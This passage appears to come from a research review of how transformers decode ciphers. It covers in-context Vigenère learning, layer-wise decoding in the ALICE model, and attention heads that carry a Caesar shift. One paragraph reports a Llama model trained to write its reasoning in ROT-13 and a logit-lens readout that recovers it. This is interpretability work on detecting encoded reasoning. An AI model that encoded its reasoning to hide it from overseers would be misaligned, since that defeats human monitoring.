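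The post offers this explanation only tentatively. Token numbers are only labels for the embedding vectors a model receives, so their regular sequence would help it shift letters only if the embeddings had a similar order, which nobody checked. Claude's tokenizer is also not public. If the models had learned a general rule for shifting these tokens, an offset one or two larger should also work, but it generally fails, which favours a fixed table. GPT-4o keeps some ability at an offset one larger, which is weak evidence for a more general rule.

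It is also unclear where the models would have learned such a table. Daniel Paleka suggested that they may know the byte values behind the tokens. The last byte of each symbol is 64 more than the code for the ordinary letter, so the first two tokens could act as an instruction to subtract 64. This would explain the size of the offset, but like the rest, it is untested.

### Learning a cipher from examples in the prompt

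In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to decode letters using solved examples in the prompt. Each prompt alternates enciphered letters with their originals and ends with an enciphered letter to decode. The key changes with every prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs. Their network has 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and they trained it from scratch on English text stripped of everything but letters.

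They began with substitution ciphers, in which any letter can stand for any other. The model did slightly better than a program that looks up letters it has already seen and guesses common letters for the rest. Something like the induction circuit could account for most of this performance.

The Vigenère cipher is closer to the puzzle because it cycles through a list of Caesar shifts. Suppose h stands for e at one point in the cycle, and k appears when the cycle returns to that point. Counting from a = 0, the shift is 7 − 4 = 3, so k stands for letter 10 − 3 = 7, which is h. All three given letters vary between prompts, so the model needs some form of modular arithmetic, as the addition networks do.

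| Shifts in the cycle during training | Shifts in the cycle during testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 100 percent accuracy after 32 examples |
| 32 | 16 | High accuracy, but only after 32 examples |
| 32 | 20 | Close to chance |
| 4 to 32 | 4 to 32 | Levels off at about 70 percent |

We would expect the first three results from a model that always looks back 32 pairs. With 16 shifts, the pair 32 places back has the right shift because the cycle has repeated exactly twice, but with 20 shifts it has the wrong one. Korrapati and colleagues conclude that the model is biased towards a 32-step cycle, but they didn't look for an attention head with this pattern.

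The model trained on cycles of different lengths stayed near 70 percent even with 1,535 examples, while a simple search program reached 100 percent after 32. The researchers think a larger model or more training might help.

The model trained on 32 shifts also used patterns in English. With fewer than 32 examples, it beat programs that were given the length of the cycle. This advantage disappeared when the messages were random letters, and the model then did about as well as a program that answers "e" whenever it can't determine the shift. This suggests the model had learned something about letter frequencies, though the experiments don't show where in the network it stored this.

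### The order in which letters become readable

In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) looked inside a transformer that breaks substitution ciphers without examples. The network, also called ALICE, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 85 million parameters. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, but training on about 1,500 of them was enough for the network to solve ciphers with new keys. On texts shorter than 128 characters, it got 1.09 percent of characters wrong on average.

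Before the final readout, ALICE averages the vectors at all positions that hold the same enciphered letter, so it always decodes that letter the same way. One version's output stage also produces a one-to-one mapping between the alphabets, from which a researcher can read the key directly. Shen and Smith consider it unreliable to recover the key from attention patterns, which would mean studying 144 separate maps for each text.

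They used two methods to follow the solution through the layers. Early-exit decoding applies the network's own final steps to the vectors after an earlier layer, as in the readouts before and after an MLP. Here is part of one example from the one-to-one version:

| After layer | Provisional text |
|---|---|
| 8 | it tamey no icarination to wive |
| 9 | it takes no iralination to mive |
| 10 | it takes no imagination to live |

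By layer 8, the network gets the common letters a, e, i, n, o and t right. Layer 9 adds k and s, which completes "takes", and layer 10 corrects g, l and m.

The second method, probing, trains a separate decoder on each layer's vectors. A probe can find information that the network's own final steps would miss, but the network may not use that information. Shen and Smith counted single letters, pairs and longer sequences in each probe's output and compared the counts with those in the original text. The counts of single letters were similar in early layers, but the counts of sequences of up to eight letters became similar only in later ones. They conclude that the network starts with letter frequencies and then builds words, much as people do.

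This order is plausible, but the probes are weaker evidence than they seem. Comparing letter counts ignores where the letters are, so "listen" and "silent" match perfectly. Long sequences would also lag behind if the network worked out letters in a random order, because every letter in a sequence has to be right. If 90 percent of letters were right and the errors were independent, only 43 percent of eight-letter sequences would be entirely right. A better comparison would use texts with the same number of errors in random positions.

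A Caesar solver may not go through these stages, because identifying e in a Caesar cipher determines the other 25 letters, which it doesn't do in a general substitution cipher. The readouts also come after whole layers, each containing attention and an MLP, so they don't show which of the two made a change.

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, then applied a similar readout, called the logit lens. In the intermediate to late layers, they could recover the English word behind the ROT-13 word the model was writing. The readout was most accurate around layer 58 of 80.

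### Attention heads that carry a shift

No published work is known to identify which heads or MLP layers a larger model uses to find an unknown shift in running text. The closest work, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025), studies how Gemma-2 9B, a language model with 42 layers, learns a shift from examples. It starts with a different task, in which a prompt such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=" should lead the model to answer 7.

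Path patching revealed a circuit that resembles the induction circuit but copies an operation instead of a token. In the hypothesized mechanism, the model first works out the ordinary answer to each example. One group of heads then attends from the answer in the prompt to the equals sign before it, and records that the answer is 1 too high. At the last equals sign, a second group attends to the earlier answers and writes "add 1" into the residual stream. Each head in this group supplies only part of the operation. For example, one head raises the logit of the ordinary answer plus 1, while another lowers the logit of the ordinary answer.

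Ye and colleagues then tested the second group on a Caesar cipher. The prompt gave 16 examples of single letters at shift 2, such as "c -> e", followed by a new letter. The researchers replaced the outputs of six heads with their outputs on a prompt at shift 0, where each letter stays the same. Accuracy fell to 36 percent, and replacing three more heads reduced it to 0. This is good evidence that the heads carry the shift, although the replacements also insert evidence for shift 0. In the addition task, setting the six heads' outputs to zero also reduced accuracy to 0 percent, so misleading replacements were not the only cause there.

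This task leaves out the main difficulty of McDougall's puzzle, because a single pair such as c and e reveals the shift without any knowledge of English. The model also did well only at shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13, so these heads don't provide a method for all 26 shifts. Ciphertexts of several letters were too hard for it.

The role of the MLP layers remains open. When Ye and colleagues patched whole layers in the addition task, they found that some MLP layers were also important at certain positions. They suggest that the heads may write the operation and later attention and MLP layers may carry it out, but they left this for future work.
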